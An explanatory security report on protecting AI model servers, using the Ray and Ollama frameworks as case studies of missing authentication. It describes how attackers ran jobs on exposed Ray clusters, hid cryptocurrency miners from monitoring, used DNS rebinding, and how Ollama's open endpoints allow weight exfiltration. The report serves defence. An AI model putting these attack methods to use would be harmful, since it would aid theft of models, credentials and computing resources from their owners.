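# Access control and container isolation in AI application frameworks: protection against model theft and unauthorised use

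## What is protected, and how access control and containers work

An AI application framework is software for building or running applications on AI models. The term covers model servers, which load a model and answer requests to it; gateways, which check requests and forward them to other services; workflow tools, which link model calls into larger programs; and cluster schedulers, which spread jobs over many machines. Organisations protect these programs largely with access control and container isolation. Access control determines who may call a program and what each caller may do. Container isolation runs a program in a restricted environment, so that an intruder who takes it over can reach as little as possible of the underlying machine.

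Access control and container isolation both come from ordinary server software, which is mostly what an AI application framework is. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 198 studies of attacks and defences, describes systems built on language models as inheriting the threats of common applications and adding some of their own. An AI server differs from other servers in what an attacker can gain from it. A few files contain the whole result of an expensive training run, the hardware is expensive enough to be worth hijacking, and even the model's answers reveal information about it.

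### The path of one request

For example, a clerk at an insurance company that runs its own model might ask an internal assistant to summarise a claim. The application on the clerk's screen builds the prompt, the text that the model will receive, from the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's question and documents from the claims database. An intruder in the application could take customers' documents and the credentials it uses to reach the database and the next machine on the request's path.

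That next machine is the API gateway. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program accepts from another.) The gateway checks who is calling, applies limits, counts tokens, and then forwards the prompt. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and providers bill by them. The gateway holds no weights, but the prompts of every application pass through it, and it may store the keys to all the services behind it, so a break-in can expose many applications at once.

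The model server receives the prompt and processes it in a batch with other waiting requests. At startup, it loads the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from storage into memory. An intruder who controls the server can reach the weights, the prompts being processed and the credential that opens the storage. The model runs on a GPU, a processor that does many calculations in parallel. The GPU's memory holds the weights and the current batch of users' data. Its computing time also needs protection, because anyone who can start jobs on the GPU can run unrelated programs at the company's expense without touching the model.

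*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a hosted model into five layers in much this way and marks the boundaries between parties who do not trust each other. One boundary is between the outside caller and the gateway. Another is inside the model server, between tenants, the customers who share the same infrastructure. The layout also depends on who owns each part. With a public API, the provider controls the gateway, the server and the weights. In a private deployment, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits, so a developer that licenses its model to a customer this way relies on the customer's defences as well as its own.

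### Unauthorised use, weight theft and model extraction

Unauthorised use means sending queries to a model, or running other work on its hardware, without the owner's permission. The model stays in place, but the owner pays for the use and legitimate users may lose service. The owner can usually end the harm by blocking the caller. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that in 2026 the cyber agencies of Canada, the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom described two forms of deliberate overuse. A denial-of-tokens attack uses up an organisation's quota or triggers its usage limits until its own staff cannot work. A denial-of-wallet attack uses expensive queries to increase the organisation's bill.

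Weight theft means copying a model's weight files. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model, and the owner cannot recover the copy by shutting the intruder out afterwards. The copy also runs outside the owner's gateway, so the gateway's limits, logs and filters do not apply. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies from the same five countries, singles out weights for protection because they embody the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into training. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a report that the company's chief executive wrote with the US research institution RAND, which identifies 38 distinct attack vectors and considers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

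Model extraction uses a model's answers to queries to reconstruct part or all of the model, or its behaviour. It needs no access to the model's files. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between exact extraction and functional imitation. Exact extraction recovers actual parameters from numerical detail in the answers, such as the probabilities the model assigned to candidate words. Functional imitation trains a cheaper model on the answers. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and it counts as extraction when the provider has not allowed it.

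Someone who copies a model by querying it may hold a valid, paid account. Authentication does not stop them, and neither does a container, because the answers leave through the interface the provider built to deliver them. The remaining controls are limits on how much each caller can ask, limits on how much detail the answers contain, and monitoring of query patterns.

Official guidance tends not to distinguish copying stored weights from extracting a model through queries. In its table for model weights, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists encryption as a control against both "Model Theft" and "Model Extraction". Encryption protects stored files from copying, but it does not prevent extraction through queries, because the server must decrypt the weights to answer them.

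### Authentication, authorisation and limits

Authentication checks who is making a request. Programs usually authenticate with an API key, a long random string that the operator issues to a caller and the caller sends with each request. The key proves only that the caller has it, so the server cannot distinguish its rightful holder from someone who copied it out of a configuration file. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* therefore advises giving every application its own token. The operator can then cancel a leaked token without cutting off other applications, and the logs show which application's token the intruder used.

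Authorisation is the decision about what an identified caller may do. Under role-based access control, an operator defines roles, attaches permissions to each role, and assigns callers to roles. Attribute-based access control adds conditions such as the caller's department, the device or the time of day; the NSA prefers it where it is feasible. In the insurance company, three identities might hold these permissions:

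| Action | Claims application | Release engineer | Model server's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a prompt and receive the answer | yes | yes | no |
| Load a new model or replace the current one | no | yes | no |
| Read the weight files in storage | no | no | yes |

The claims application can query the model at any time. If it sends a request to replace the model, the server identifies the application by its key but rejects the request because the key doesn't carry that permission. The storage system also rejects any request from the application for the weight files.

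All this depends on a check at every endpoint, meaning every address where the server accepts a particular kind of request. Management endpoints need the check most because they can change or move models, settings or jobs. If a server authenticates callers but does not check what each one is authorised to do, it will accept the claims application's key for the release engineer's work. If developers protect the prompt endpoint but leave a management endpoint open, a stranger who cannot send the model a prompt can still replace it with another model. When only the gateway requires a key, anyone who can reach the model server by another network route bypasses the check, so an operator who relies on the gateway must also close the other routes.

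The right-hand column of the table shows a limit that tidier roles cannot remove. The model server must read the weights to work. If a flaw in its code lets a caller run commands inside the server, the intruder acts under the server's account. The storage system, working correctly, will then release the files because that account has permission to read them.

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens a caller may use in a given time. It works best on top of authentication, since a caller who can use a hundred identities gets a hundred allowances. A stolen key limited to 100,000 tokens a minute can still consume 144 million tokens in a day, because the limit slows the loss without capping the total. When the loss is computing time, that may keep the damage tolerable until somebody notices. A rate limit also slows model extraction, but how much this helps depends on how many answers the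 extractor needs and how many accounts he can open.

### How a container is made

Access control determines which requests are allowed, while containers limit what an intruder can do once they are running code inside the server. A Linux container starts from an image, a package of the application's code and the libraries it needs. The running container is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel, the core of the operating system, restricts through several separate mechanisms.

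Namespaces control which resources are visible to the processes in a container. In *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments*, written for the US standards institute NIST, Chandramouli (2017) explains that the kernel divides its global tables into separate instances, so that each container can have its own root directory, list of processes, users and network connections. A process cannot open a file that does not exist in its view of the disk. However, Chandramouli notes that some resources, including devices, have no namespaces. A GPU is a device, so a container that runs a model on one needs additional software to access it.

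Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much processor time, memory and disk traffic a container may use, which stops one container from starving the others. According to the documentation for Docker, a widely used container program, control groups play no part in preventing one container from reaching another's data.

Capabilities divide up the power of root, the administrator account that can do anything on a traditional Linux system. An operator can let a process open a reserved network port without letting it attach disks or load code into the kernel. Docker starts containers with a short list of permitted capabilities and drops the rest, so root inside a container is much weaker than root on the host. Docker can also map the container's root to an unprivileged account on the host, but doesn't by default.

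System-call filters restrict which services a program can request from the kernel, such as opening a file or starting a process. Linux offers hundreds of these calls, and most programs need only some of them. The Linux filter, seccomp, rejects the others, so an intruder can't exploit flaws in them. Docker combines seccomp with dropped capabilities and AppArmor, a system of per-program access rules, and argues that the combination probably protects against unknown kernel flaws about as well as known ones. This is Docker's inference about its own product, and it applies only if nobody has given the container extra capabilities or started it in privileged mode, which lifts most of the restrictions.

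### The shared kernel, and how a virtual machine differs

These mechanisms are all part of the host's kernel, which all its containers share. O'Reilly's *Docker security* calls the shared kernel a single point of failure. A kernel flaw can let a process leave its container and take over the host, which security engineers call a container escape. From the host, an intruder can reach the other containers. Chandramouli assumes an attack that begins earlier, with a vulnerable application or a faulty configuration, and then moves to the container runtime (the program that sets containers up) and the kernel.

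Faulty configuration deserves as much attention as kernel flaws. Docker's background service runs with root privileges by default, and it can start a container with write access to the host's entire disk. Anyone who can send commands to the service therefore controls the host without exploiting a software flaw, so isolation depends on restricting access to the service. Docker advises that only trusted users should control it, and warns that other containers may be able to reach its interface even behind a firewall. Containers on the same host can also exchange network traffic unless the operator restricts it.

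Each virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware presented by a program called a hypervisor. An intruder who defeats that kernel controls one virtual machine and still has to defeat the hypervisor to reach the host. Virtual machines are larger and slower to start than containers. CyberDefenders' *Containerization* puts virtual machines at gigabytes in size and seconds to start, and containers at megabytes and milliseconds. Operators can get some of the benefits of both by running containers inside a virtual machine, where the containers share that machine's kernel instead of the host's. Bad configuration can still undermine the stronger boundary. Docker points out that administrators can share the host's whole disk with a virtual machine, just as they can with a container.

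A container around a model server does not hide the weights from an intruder who has taken over the server, because the weights have to be inside the container with the program that uses them. The container does protect the host, the neighbouring containers and any models stored elsewhere. When one server answers several customers, it handles all their requests inside the same container, so any separation between customers has to come from the server's own code. Zhou and colleagues describe model servers that process different customers' requests in one batch and reuse stored intermediate results between them.

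### Least privilege and defence in depth

Two classical principles of computer security govern how engineers combine these tools. The first, least privilege, means that each person and program gets only the access its task requires. Examples are the claims application's key in the table and a container without the right to load kernel code. Least privilege limits what an attacker gains from a break-in but does not make a break-in less likely.

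Defence in depth means using several controls so that one failure does not expose the whole system. How much this helps depends on whether the controls fail independently. If two barriers each fail against one attack in ten, and the failures are independent, an attacker passes both once in a hundred attempts. If they fail together because one stolen administrator's password opens both, the attacker passes once in ten attempts, the same as with one barrier. The NSA recommends both principles by name, but warns that advanced attackers combine several methods to penetrate layered defences more effectively.

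### What official guidance recommends for model serving

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in February for developers, security experts and policy staff, is the most recent broad guide. For deployed models, RAND recommends unique tokens with minimum privileges, encryption of keys and certificates, and firewalls, gateways and network segmentation around APIs. Segmentation means dividing a network so that machines in one part cannot freely reach another. RAND also recommends using tools to check container configurations and runtime behaviour, and monitoring applications for misuse, including extraction attempts.

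The recommendations for the weights themselves are stricter. RAND's *Deploy* recommends role-based restrictions, separate network segments for the systems that process weights, storage that outsiders cannot reach, and regular patching. It also recommends badges and guards, since software controls do not stop someone from carrying out a disk. The NSA goes further on several points. It recommends two-person control over access to weights, so that no employee can copy them alone, and storage in a dedicated restricted zone or a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for keys and other secrets. Users and administrators should have distinct rights. APIs should return only the minimum data a task needs. This is one of the few recommendations on either list that directly concerns extraction.

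The NSA advises running models "within hardened containers or virtual machines (VMs)", which presents either as acceptable. Its guidance is chiefly for organisations that run externally developed models on their own premises or in private clouds. Either option may be adequate for a company running one model on its own hardware. The choice matters much more on a host that strangers share, because containers use a common kernel while each VM has its own.

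These are lists of good practice. RAND gives a short reason for each control and ranks the lifecycle controls by the threats they address, but neither RAND nor the NSA measures how often a control stops an attack. NIST is still preparing a more formal American standard, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), which had "AI" in its name until October 2026. It will adapt the US government's general catalogue of security controls to AI systems and will cover model weights, among other components. NIST expects the common foundation to be methods similar to those used for any other software.

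RAND and the NSA both recommend encrypting stored weights, and RAND also recommends encrypting them in transit, but the model server must decrypt them to run the model. RAND therefore also recommends encrypting data in use through confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a program's memory and keys can be withheld until after attestation, a signed statement of what software is running. Without such hardware, an intruder who controls the model server can read the weights, however well the company protects the files on disk.

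## Ray: leaving authentication to the network

Ray is an open-source cluster scheduler that spreads Python programs over many machines. An intruder usually takes over a model server by exploiting a flaw in its code, but doesn't need one with Ray, which is designed to run the code it receives. Until November 2025, the open-source version could not check who sent that code. Anyscale, which maintains Ray and sells a hosted version, left that check to the operator's network.

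### What the Jobs API does

Training a large model, or serving one to many users, can take more memory and computing power than one machine has. Ray joins machines into a cluster and divides a program's work among them. Oligo Security's investigation *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* cites Anyscale's claim that Uber, Amazon and OpenAI run Ray in production.

Suppose the insurance company wants to retrain its claims model on eight GPU machines. An engineer sends a job to Ray's Jobs API, a management endpoint at the same address as the dashboard, the web page for monitoring the cluster. The job is a command plus any code it needs. Ray starts the job and places the work on machines with free GPUs. The code then uses the cluster's credentials to fetch the weights and several years of claims from storage. If a stranger can reach the Jobs API and sends a job, Ray runs it in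 the same way, with access to the same GPUs and credentials.

According to Ray's own guidance, *Security*, anyone who can access the ports of the dashboard, the Jobs API or the remote client can execute arbitrary code on the cluster. Also according to the guidance, Ray doesn't try to isolate jobs from each other and has no access controls for developers who share a cluster. If the insurer let its claims application submit jobs, the application could also replace the model and read the weight files.

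Bishop Fox, one of the security firms that examined Ray in 2023, found that an attacker could obtain any data, scripts or files stored in a cluster. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* reports that on a cluster in Amazon's cloud, the attacker could also retrieve highly privileged account credentials. With those credentials, the damage can spread beyond the cluster. Running Ray in containers gives only partial protection, because a malicious job can still access whatever the operator put in the container for legitimate jobs.

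### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

Bishop Fox, Sierra Haex and Protect AI disclosed five vulnerabilities in Ray to Anyscale in late 2023. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the missing authentication on the Jobs API, which Anyscale said was neither a vulnerability nor a bug. *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, its page in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, marks the entry "Disputed" and records the vendor's position that Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. The CVE programme does not decide which party is right when an entry is disputed.

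Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) defends this approach by arguing that anyone who can send requests to the dashboard can already run any code through it, by design, so a second way to run code gives them no new privileges. It concludes that security must be enforced outside the cluster, where the operator decides which machines can connect. Anyscale had considered adding a login but held back because it feared that users would trust the login too much and that it would provide only "the facade of security".

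That fear is reasonable for a program built like Ray, because a login on the Jobs API would not separate one job from another once both were running. A company that opened its cluster to the internet because a password made it feel safe would be relying on that password alone to protect its models and its cloud account. Anyscale still conceded that reasonable people could differ, and promised authentication in a future release as an extra layer of defence. According to Oligo, Anyscale postponed the work because it was complex and might break existing installations.

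The critics base their case on how people use Ray. Oligo found public deployment templates in which the dashboard listens on every network interface, which can expose a cluster to the internet without anyone choosing to. The industry experts Oligo consulted did not know about the Jobs API. Users who did see the problem could struggle to act on it, since following a written warning takes the skill and authority to build the network it describes. In a thread on Ray's discussion forum, *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*, a user who managed a few GPU machines by hand worried about their security after finding no authentication in version 2.6 and no way to limit which network interface Ray used.

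Oligo's second complaint was that companies could miss the vulnerability, because they rely on scanners that compare their software with lists of known vulnerabilities, and many scanners skip disputed entries. In 2024 Google's open-source vulnerability database, OSV, did not contain CVE-2023-48022. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* now lists it and flags it as disputed, but a scanner can still do little with the entry. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) note in *ShadowRay 2.0* that there is no version to upgrade to. The entry names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, although later versions also accepted jobs from anyone. The risk depends entirely on whether a cluster is on a closed network or the open internet, which a scanner that checks version numbers cannot determine.

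Anyscale's claim that Ray was working as designed is convincing, but so is its critics' claim that a warning was not enough, which two campaigns of attacks support.

### The first ShadowRay campaign

In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had been submitting jobs to exposed Ray clusters, and named the campaign ShadowRay. The report's headline refers to thousands of compromised servers, while its text refers to "hundreds of compromised clusters". Both can be true because each cluster contains many machines, but the figure for clusters is more reliable.

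Oligo infers that the campaign goes back at least seven months, to 5 September 2023, because a server connected with the earliest cryptocurrency miner it found began accepting connections on that date. The miner itself, a program that uses computing time to earn money, dated from 21 February 2024.

Most of the clusters that Oligo identified already contained miners or programs that gave the attackers remote control. The job history on some machines showed that the attackers had successfully read the file of password hashes, the scrambled forms in which Linux stores passwords. Oligo also found many other secrets within their reach:

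- passwords for production databases, and private keys for logging in to other machines
- tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe
- access to cloud accounts, often from clusters running with root privileges

Oligo concludes that attackers could steal models or tamper with them during training, but it documents no case in which they copied weights. It does show that they used hardware without authorisation and stole some credentials. It estimates that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost a billion dollars. It quotes prices of up to $858,480 a year for one machine, and at that price a billion dollars would pay for about 1,165 machines for a year.

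On one machine, the attackers could not become administrator because the standard Linux tool they tried to use was not installed. Many clusters already ran as root, however, so the attackers would not have needed the tool there.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) described the affected clusters as misconfigured and offered a tool that checks a cluster for accidental exposure. It added that the issue did not affect the clusters Anyscale hosts itself, which have authentication enabled. A spokesperson told TechTarget that, to the company's knowledge, no Anyscale customers had reported related malicious activity. The worry about a facade of security is hard to reconcile with Anyscale's use of authentication on its own service, where its staff also look after the network. Users of the free version had no built-in login and no Anyscale staff to look after their networks.

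### ShadowRay 2.0 and the figure of 230,000

Lumelsky and Elbaz, who work at Oligo, found a second campaign in early November 2025, in which different attackers exploited the same lack of authentication. One group, operating as IronErn440, sent small test jobs to addresses across the internet to see which clusters would run them. It then used Ray's scheduler to start its code on every machine in a cluster, so one accepted request could be enough to take over thousands of machines. Some of the compromised clusters then searched for others.

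The group limited its miners to about 60 per cent of the processors and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring, so that the owners would be less likely to notice. It also shut down rival miners. On 5 November, GitLab removed the account the group used to distribute its code, and the group moved to GitHub within days. GitHub blocked it on 17 November, but the group had a new account two hours later. The operation may have begun as early as September 2024.

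Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000. They confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or already compromised, and give no total for compromised servers. They also say that some of the servers were honeypots, decoys set up to attract attackers. Writers sometimes misreport the 230,000 figure as the number of hacked servers. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* correctly reports it as the number of servers accessible from the web, but then wrongly describes many servers belonging to start-ups and research labs as compromised. Oligo wrote only that many of the exposed servers belonged to these organisations.

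It is also unclear how much exposure grew. Lumelsky and Elbaz contrast the 230,000 with "the few thousand" of early 2024, but the caption on their chart describes a tenfold increase to more than 200,000, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. In either case, the number of exposed servers rose steeply after the first campaign made the danger public.

The attackers took credentials that gave full control of a production application's MySQL database. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. The processors were running at full capacity on 60 per cent of it. One server had access to a network drive with 240 gigabytes of source code, models and datasets, and other machines held files of proprietary weights. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that attackers could have stolen these models but, as in 2024, do not show that anyone did. Copying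 a file leaves the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed.

### Token authentication in Ray 2.52.0

Three days after Oligo published its second report, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced the login that Anyscale had promised two years earlier. It arrived with version 2.52.0 on 26 November. The operator creates a token, a secret string, and gives the same one to every machine in the cluster and every program that connects to it. Ray checks the token on requests from outside and on most of the traffic between its own components. Ray's guide for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, shows that if the insurer's engineer forgets to supply the token, the cluster rejects the job with a missing-token error. The ShadowRay attackers presented no credentials, so a token check would have blocked them at the Jobs API.

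Version 2.52.0 left this check off unless the operator enabled it. Saglam gives ease of migration as the reason. A cluster works only if all its machines and clients have the same token, so a sudden change of default could have stopped working clusters until their operators had distributed one. (His post calls the feature "opt-out", evidently a slip, since users had to opt in.)

On the day of the release, VulnCheck, a security firm authorised to assign CVE numbers, filed CVE-2025-34351 against the default. The original entry called it an insecure default configuration because a remote attacker with network access could still run code on a newly installed cluster. VulnCheck withdrew the entry six days later at the request of MITRE, which heads that branch of the CVE programme. According to NVD, the assignment was withdrawn because it did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's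 own security model. NVD later added a second reason, that it conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

The second reason is administrative, since both entries describe a Jobs API that accepts jobs from unauthenticated users. The first has wider consequences, because if the vendor's security model determines what counts as a vulnerability, a vendor can keep a dangerous default out of the catalogue by documenting it. CVE-2023-48022 was not rejected and remains listed as disputed, although Anyscale's objection to it is the same. Rejected entries, unlike disputed ones, do not appear in the database's search results unless a user asks for them.

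The token offers limited protection even when enabled. According to Ray's documentation, it does not expire, Ray stores it as plain text, and it crosses the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. Because the whole cluster shares one token, the token does not show who is using it, and operators cannot follow RAND's advice to give each application its own. Replacing a leaked token requires restarting the cluster and updating every client.

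Operators who run Ray on Kubernetes can control access more tightly by following Ray's instructions for giving a named user permission to use a particular cluster. Anyscale has since added built-in support for network restrictions and for certificates that let both ends of a connection identify themselves to each other. None of this isolates two jobs on the same cluster, and Ray's guidance is still to use separate clusters for work that must stay apart.

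### A web page inside the boundary

Version 2.52.0 also fixed CVE-2025-62593, which weakened the case for relying on the network more than ShadowRay had. The ShadowRay victims had exposed their clusters against the maintainers' advice, whereas this flaw affected developers who ran Ray on their own laptops, where it could not be reached directly from the internet.

A web browser runs code from every site its user visits, and that code can send requests to other programs on the same machine. Ray tried to block requests from browsers by checking the label with which a browser identifies itself, but Firefox and Safari let a page change that label, so the check was easy to evade. Browsers also have a same-origin policy, which prevents a page from one site from interacting freely with another. The attack gets around this policy with DNS rebinding. After the page has loaded, the attacker makes his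 site's name point to the developer's own computer. Because the browser identifies sites by name, it treats the local Ray instance as part of the attacker's site and lets the page submit a job. A developer could be attacked just by visiting a malicious page, or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement.

A researcher at Oligo had suggested the first step of the attack, and one at the security company Socket worked out the complete attack. Their advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) reproduces in part, attributes the vulnerability to the "longstanding decision" not to authenticate callers. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), which has a fuller text, warns that the same method can reach Ray clusters elsewhere on a company's private network. It describes the browser as a confused deputy, a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its access for them.

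A firewall cannot stop this attack, because only the web page that the employee loads crosses it. The job travels from the employee's browser to Ray, and both are inside the boundary. Saglam (2026) writes in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that every host and service inside the perimeter is in effect authorised to submit work. On these terms, the browser was authorised too. A token does not depend on where a request comes from. The malicious page can reach Ray but can neither read nor guess the token, so Ray rejects the job. The token would still protect Ray if the browser's defences and Ray's own browser check both failed, so it provides the independent layer that defence in depth needs.

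CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue on 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the fix, and gave federal civilian agencies until 20 August to deal with it. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* reports that attackers were actively exploiting it. A KEV listing confirms that exploitation has happened but does not show how many victims there were. Saglam advised upgrading and enabling the token on development machines as well as in production. He now described isolation and authentication as complementary, which is close to what critics had argued in 2024.

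### Who is responsible for the default

Ray's guidance divides responsibility for security between developers, who must run only trusted code, and platform providers, who must put the machines they supply on a controlled network. It assigns none to the maintainers, who choose the default settings for new clusters. This division suits a large company with a platform team, but the forum user with a few GPU machines was both developer and platform provider.

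Oligo also puts much of the burden on users, telling them not to trust defaults or rely on maintainers. The remaining disagreement is about what should happen when users fail to secure a cluster properly. If token authentication is off by default, a cluster with a forgotten setting works normally but accepts jobs from anyone who can connect. If it is on by default, the same oversight stops the cluster from working and produces an error message, which is irritating but alerts the operator before an attacker finds the problem.

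Anyscale has been moving to the second arrangement in stages. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turned tokens on by default for local clusters, so a Python script that starts Ray on a laptop now creates a token automatically. Starting Ray from the command line is less safe, because Ray uses a token if it finds one and otherwise logs a warning and starts without authentication. Some of the developers whom CVE-2025-62593 put at risk start Ray this way, so they can still end up running it without authentication.

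Version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters, including the large multi-machine ones that the ShadowRay attackers took over. In autumn 2026 the documentation still included instructions to distribute tokens before upgrading to 2.61, which suggests that the change had not yet reached these clusters. According to Ray's development documentation, under the new rules a cluster's main machine will not start from the command line without a token, and a mismatch between machines never makes the cluster fall back to running without one. Operators can still disable authentication, but they have to do so on every machine and every client. Ray then logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it. Clusters on older versions keep the old default.

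## Ollama: a model server without a login

Ollama is a free, open-source model server for running language models on one's own computer. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) reports that it has more than 170,000 stars on GitHub and 100 million downloads from Docker Hub, a public library of container images. Ollama has no login and, like older versions of Ray, relies on the network to keep strangers out. Its default setting is safer than Ray's was, because a new installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on until the owner opens it to others. Many owners have done so, some probably without realising it.

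### How Ollama serves a model

When a user picks a model from an online library, Ollama downloads the weight files to a folder on the computer's disk. It also runs a small web server that other programs send prompts to. According to Ollama's documentation, the server loads a model when a request names it and by default unloads it after five minutes. When the server is busy, it holds up to 512 requests in a queue and rejects any others with an error.

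A claims adjuster at the insurance company might install Ollama on her workstation to summarise letters. A login would gain her little while hers is the only machine that can connect. If six colleagues want to use the model too, she can quickly open the server to the office network, but Ollama gives her no way to let them use the model without also letting them manage it.

### Which address Ollama listens on

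A server program listens on a network address and a port, a number that distinguishes the program from others on the machine. Every computer reserves the address 127.0.0.1 for connections from itself, so other machines can't reach a program that listens only there. A program that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on all the machine's addresses.

Ollama's documentation gives the server's default address as 127.0.0.1, port 11434. NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail* and SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* agree, and The Hacker News reports the same address for the Windows desktop program. Cyera gives the default as 0.0.0.0, which is therefore wrong for desktop installations. To let other machines connect, the owner changes the OLLAMA_HOST setting, and the documentation uses 0.0.0.0 as its sample value. An owner who copies that value to let in one other machine opens the server on all of the host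 machine's network addresses.

The command that Ollama publishes for starting its Docker image connects port 11434 of the container to port 11434 of the host without naming a host address. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* explains that a port published this way accepts connections at all the host's addresses, and calls the practice "insecure by default". This forwarding wouldn't work if Ollama listened only on the container's own 127.0.0.1, so the image must listen more widely than the desktop program does. Someone who follows the official instructions therefore gets a server that is open to the network without setting OLLAMA_HOST. Adding 127.0.0.1 to the port option limits access to the host itself, though before version 28 of Docker, machines on the same local network could still connect.

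Running Ollama in a container thus protects the host better but leaves the model server more exposed. A home router or office firewall usually blocks unexpected connections from the internet, but a rented cloud server with a public address may have nothing in front of it to block them.

A server can also be open to the internet while listening only on 127.0.0.1. Ollama's documentation gives one-line commands for ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel, services that give a local program a public address. The tunnel's software runs on the same machine as Ollama and relays outside requests to it, so Ollama receives them as local connections. An administrator who checks only the listening address will not see that the server is exposed.

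### Using a model and managing models

Ollama's inference endpoints, which return a model's answers, include one for single prompts and one for conversations. Its management endpoints, on the same port, can download a model from another server, build a new model from an uploaded file, or upload a stored model to another server. Neither kind of endpoint requires a key, so every caller has the permissions of both the claims application and the release engineer in the insurance company's permissions table.

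Oligo reported six vulnerabilities to Ollama's maintainers in May 2024. The maintainers accepted four and disputed the other two, which concerned management endpoints that worked as designed. According to Oligo's *More Models, More ProbLLMs*, published that October, an unauthenticated caller could make the server upload its stored models to a machine the caller controlled, or download a model from an untrusted source. Oligo calls the second case model poisoning, because an application might use an altered model in place of the original. Repeated downloads could also fill the disk.

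A thief can use the upload to steal weights without exploiting a flaw in the code or running a program on the server, because Ollama itself reads the files and sends them. File permissions don't prevent this, since Ollama needs to read the weights. An ordinary container doesn't prevent it either, because Docker lets containers open outgoing connections.

The maintainers answered that "we do recommend folks filter which endpoints are exposed to end-users" with a proxy or similar program. Oligo objected that the documentation did not back this up and that many people deployed Ollama as is. The dispute over Ray's defaults was much the same. Oligo also pointed out that two other model servers, TorchServe and Triton, put their management functions on a separate port. An operator can therefore open the inference port and block the management port with a simple firewall rule, whereas filtering Ollama's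 endpoints requires a program that reads the path of every request.

Ollama's documentation still weakens the maintainers' case. Its sample configuration for Nginx, a common proxy, forwards requests for every path and adds no login, so an owner who follows the advice to use a proxy and copies this example does not filter any requests.

The upload endpoint matters more when a model's weights are not public. The three most common model families in SentinelLABS's scans were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, whose weights anyone can download, so a thief gains little by copying them from a stranger's server. A thief would gain more from a model that the insurer has trained further on its own claims. Oligo wrote that many users deploy private models but did not say how many.

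### What an allow-list permits

Suppose the insurer moves Ollama to a shared machine, keeps it listening on 127.0.0.1, and puts Nginx in front of it. The claims application needs only the conversation endpoint, so the administrator writes one rule that forwards requests for that path and another that rejects everything else.

| Request | Ollama's sample configuration | Allow-list |
|---|---|---|
| Send a prompt to `/api/chat` | forwarded | forwarded |
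| Choose which stored model answers | forwarded | forwarded |
| Keep a model in memory, or unload it, through `/api/chat` | forwarded | forwarded |
| Download a model with `/api/pull` | forwarded | rejected |
| Build a model with `/api/create` | forwarded | rejected |
| Upload a model with `/api/push` | forwarded | rejected |

The allow-list blocks both operations that Oligo and the maintainers argued about. It is safer than a list of forbidden paths, which would let through any management endpoint that a later version of Ollama added. The release engineer can still manage models by logging in to the machine and using Ollama's command line.

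The rule checks the path of a request but not who sent it, so until the administrator adds a login, anyone who can reach the proxy can use the model at the insurer's expense. The model's name is in the body of the request, which the rule doesn't check, so a caller can use any stored model, including one that another department is still testing. A caller who asks enough questions can also train an imitation of a model on its answers.

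Callers can also manage memory through the conversation endpoint. A request can tell Ollama to keep a model loaded indefinitely or to unload it immediately after answering, which overrides the operator's setting. One careless colleague could fill the GPU's memory with a model nobody else uses, or make everyone wait while Ollama reloads the model they need. To prevent this, the proxy would have to inspect the contents of requests, or the claims application would have to build the requests itself and give users only a text box.

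Starting Ollama's container with the official Docker command would defeat the allow-list, because callers could connect to port 11434 directly.

### Counting the open servers

SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, studied open Ollama servers with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. About 36 per cent of the hosts, or 63,000, appeared exactly once. The 13 per cent that appeared more than 100 times, about 23,000 hosts, produced nearly 76 per cent of the observations. SentinelLABS also puts its "persistent core" at about 23,000 hosts.

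The larger number is the total of all hosts seen at any time during the study. Some computers may be counted more than once, since 56 per cent of the hosts were on fixed-access telecom networks. These include home internet connections, whose addresses often change. Dividing the number of observations by the number of days gives about 24,700 a day, which is probably a better guide to how many servers were open at once.

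Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) supports this estimate. In a single day in September 2025, Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts. More than half were in one of Amazon's networks, and over 70 per cent of those ran 49 or more services. No host at Hetzner, the next largest provider, ran more than 26. Ordinary servers rarely run so many services, and Censys concluded that many of the Amazon hosts were honeypots. It removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

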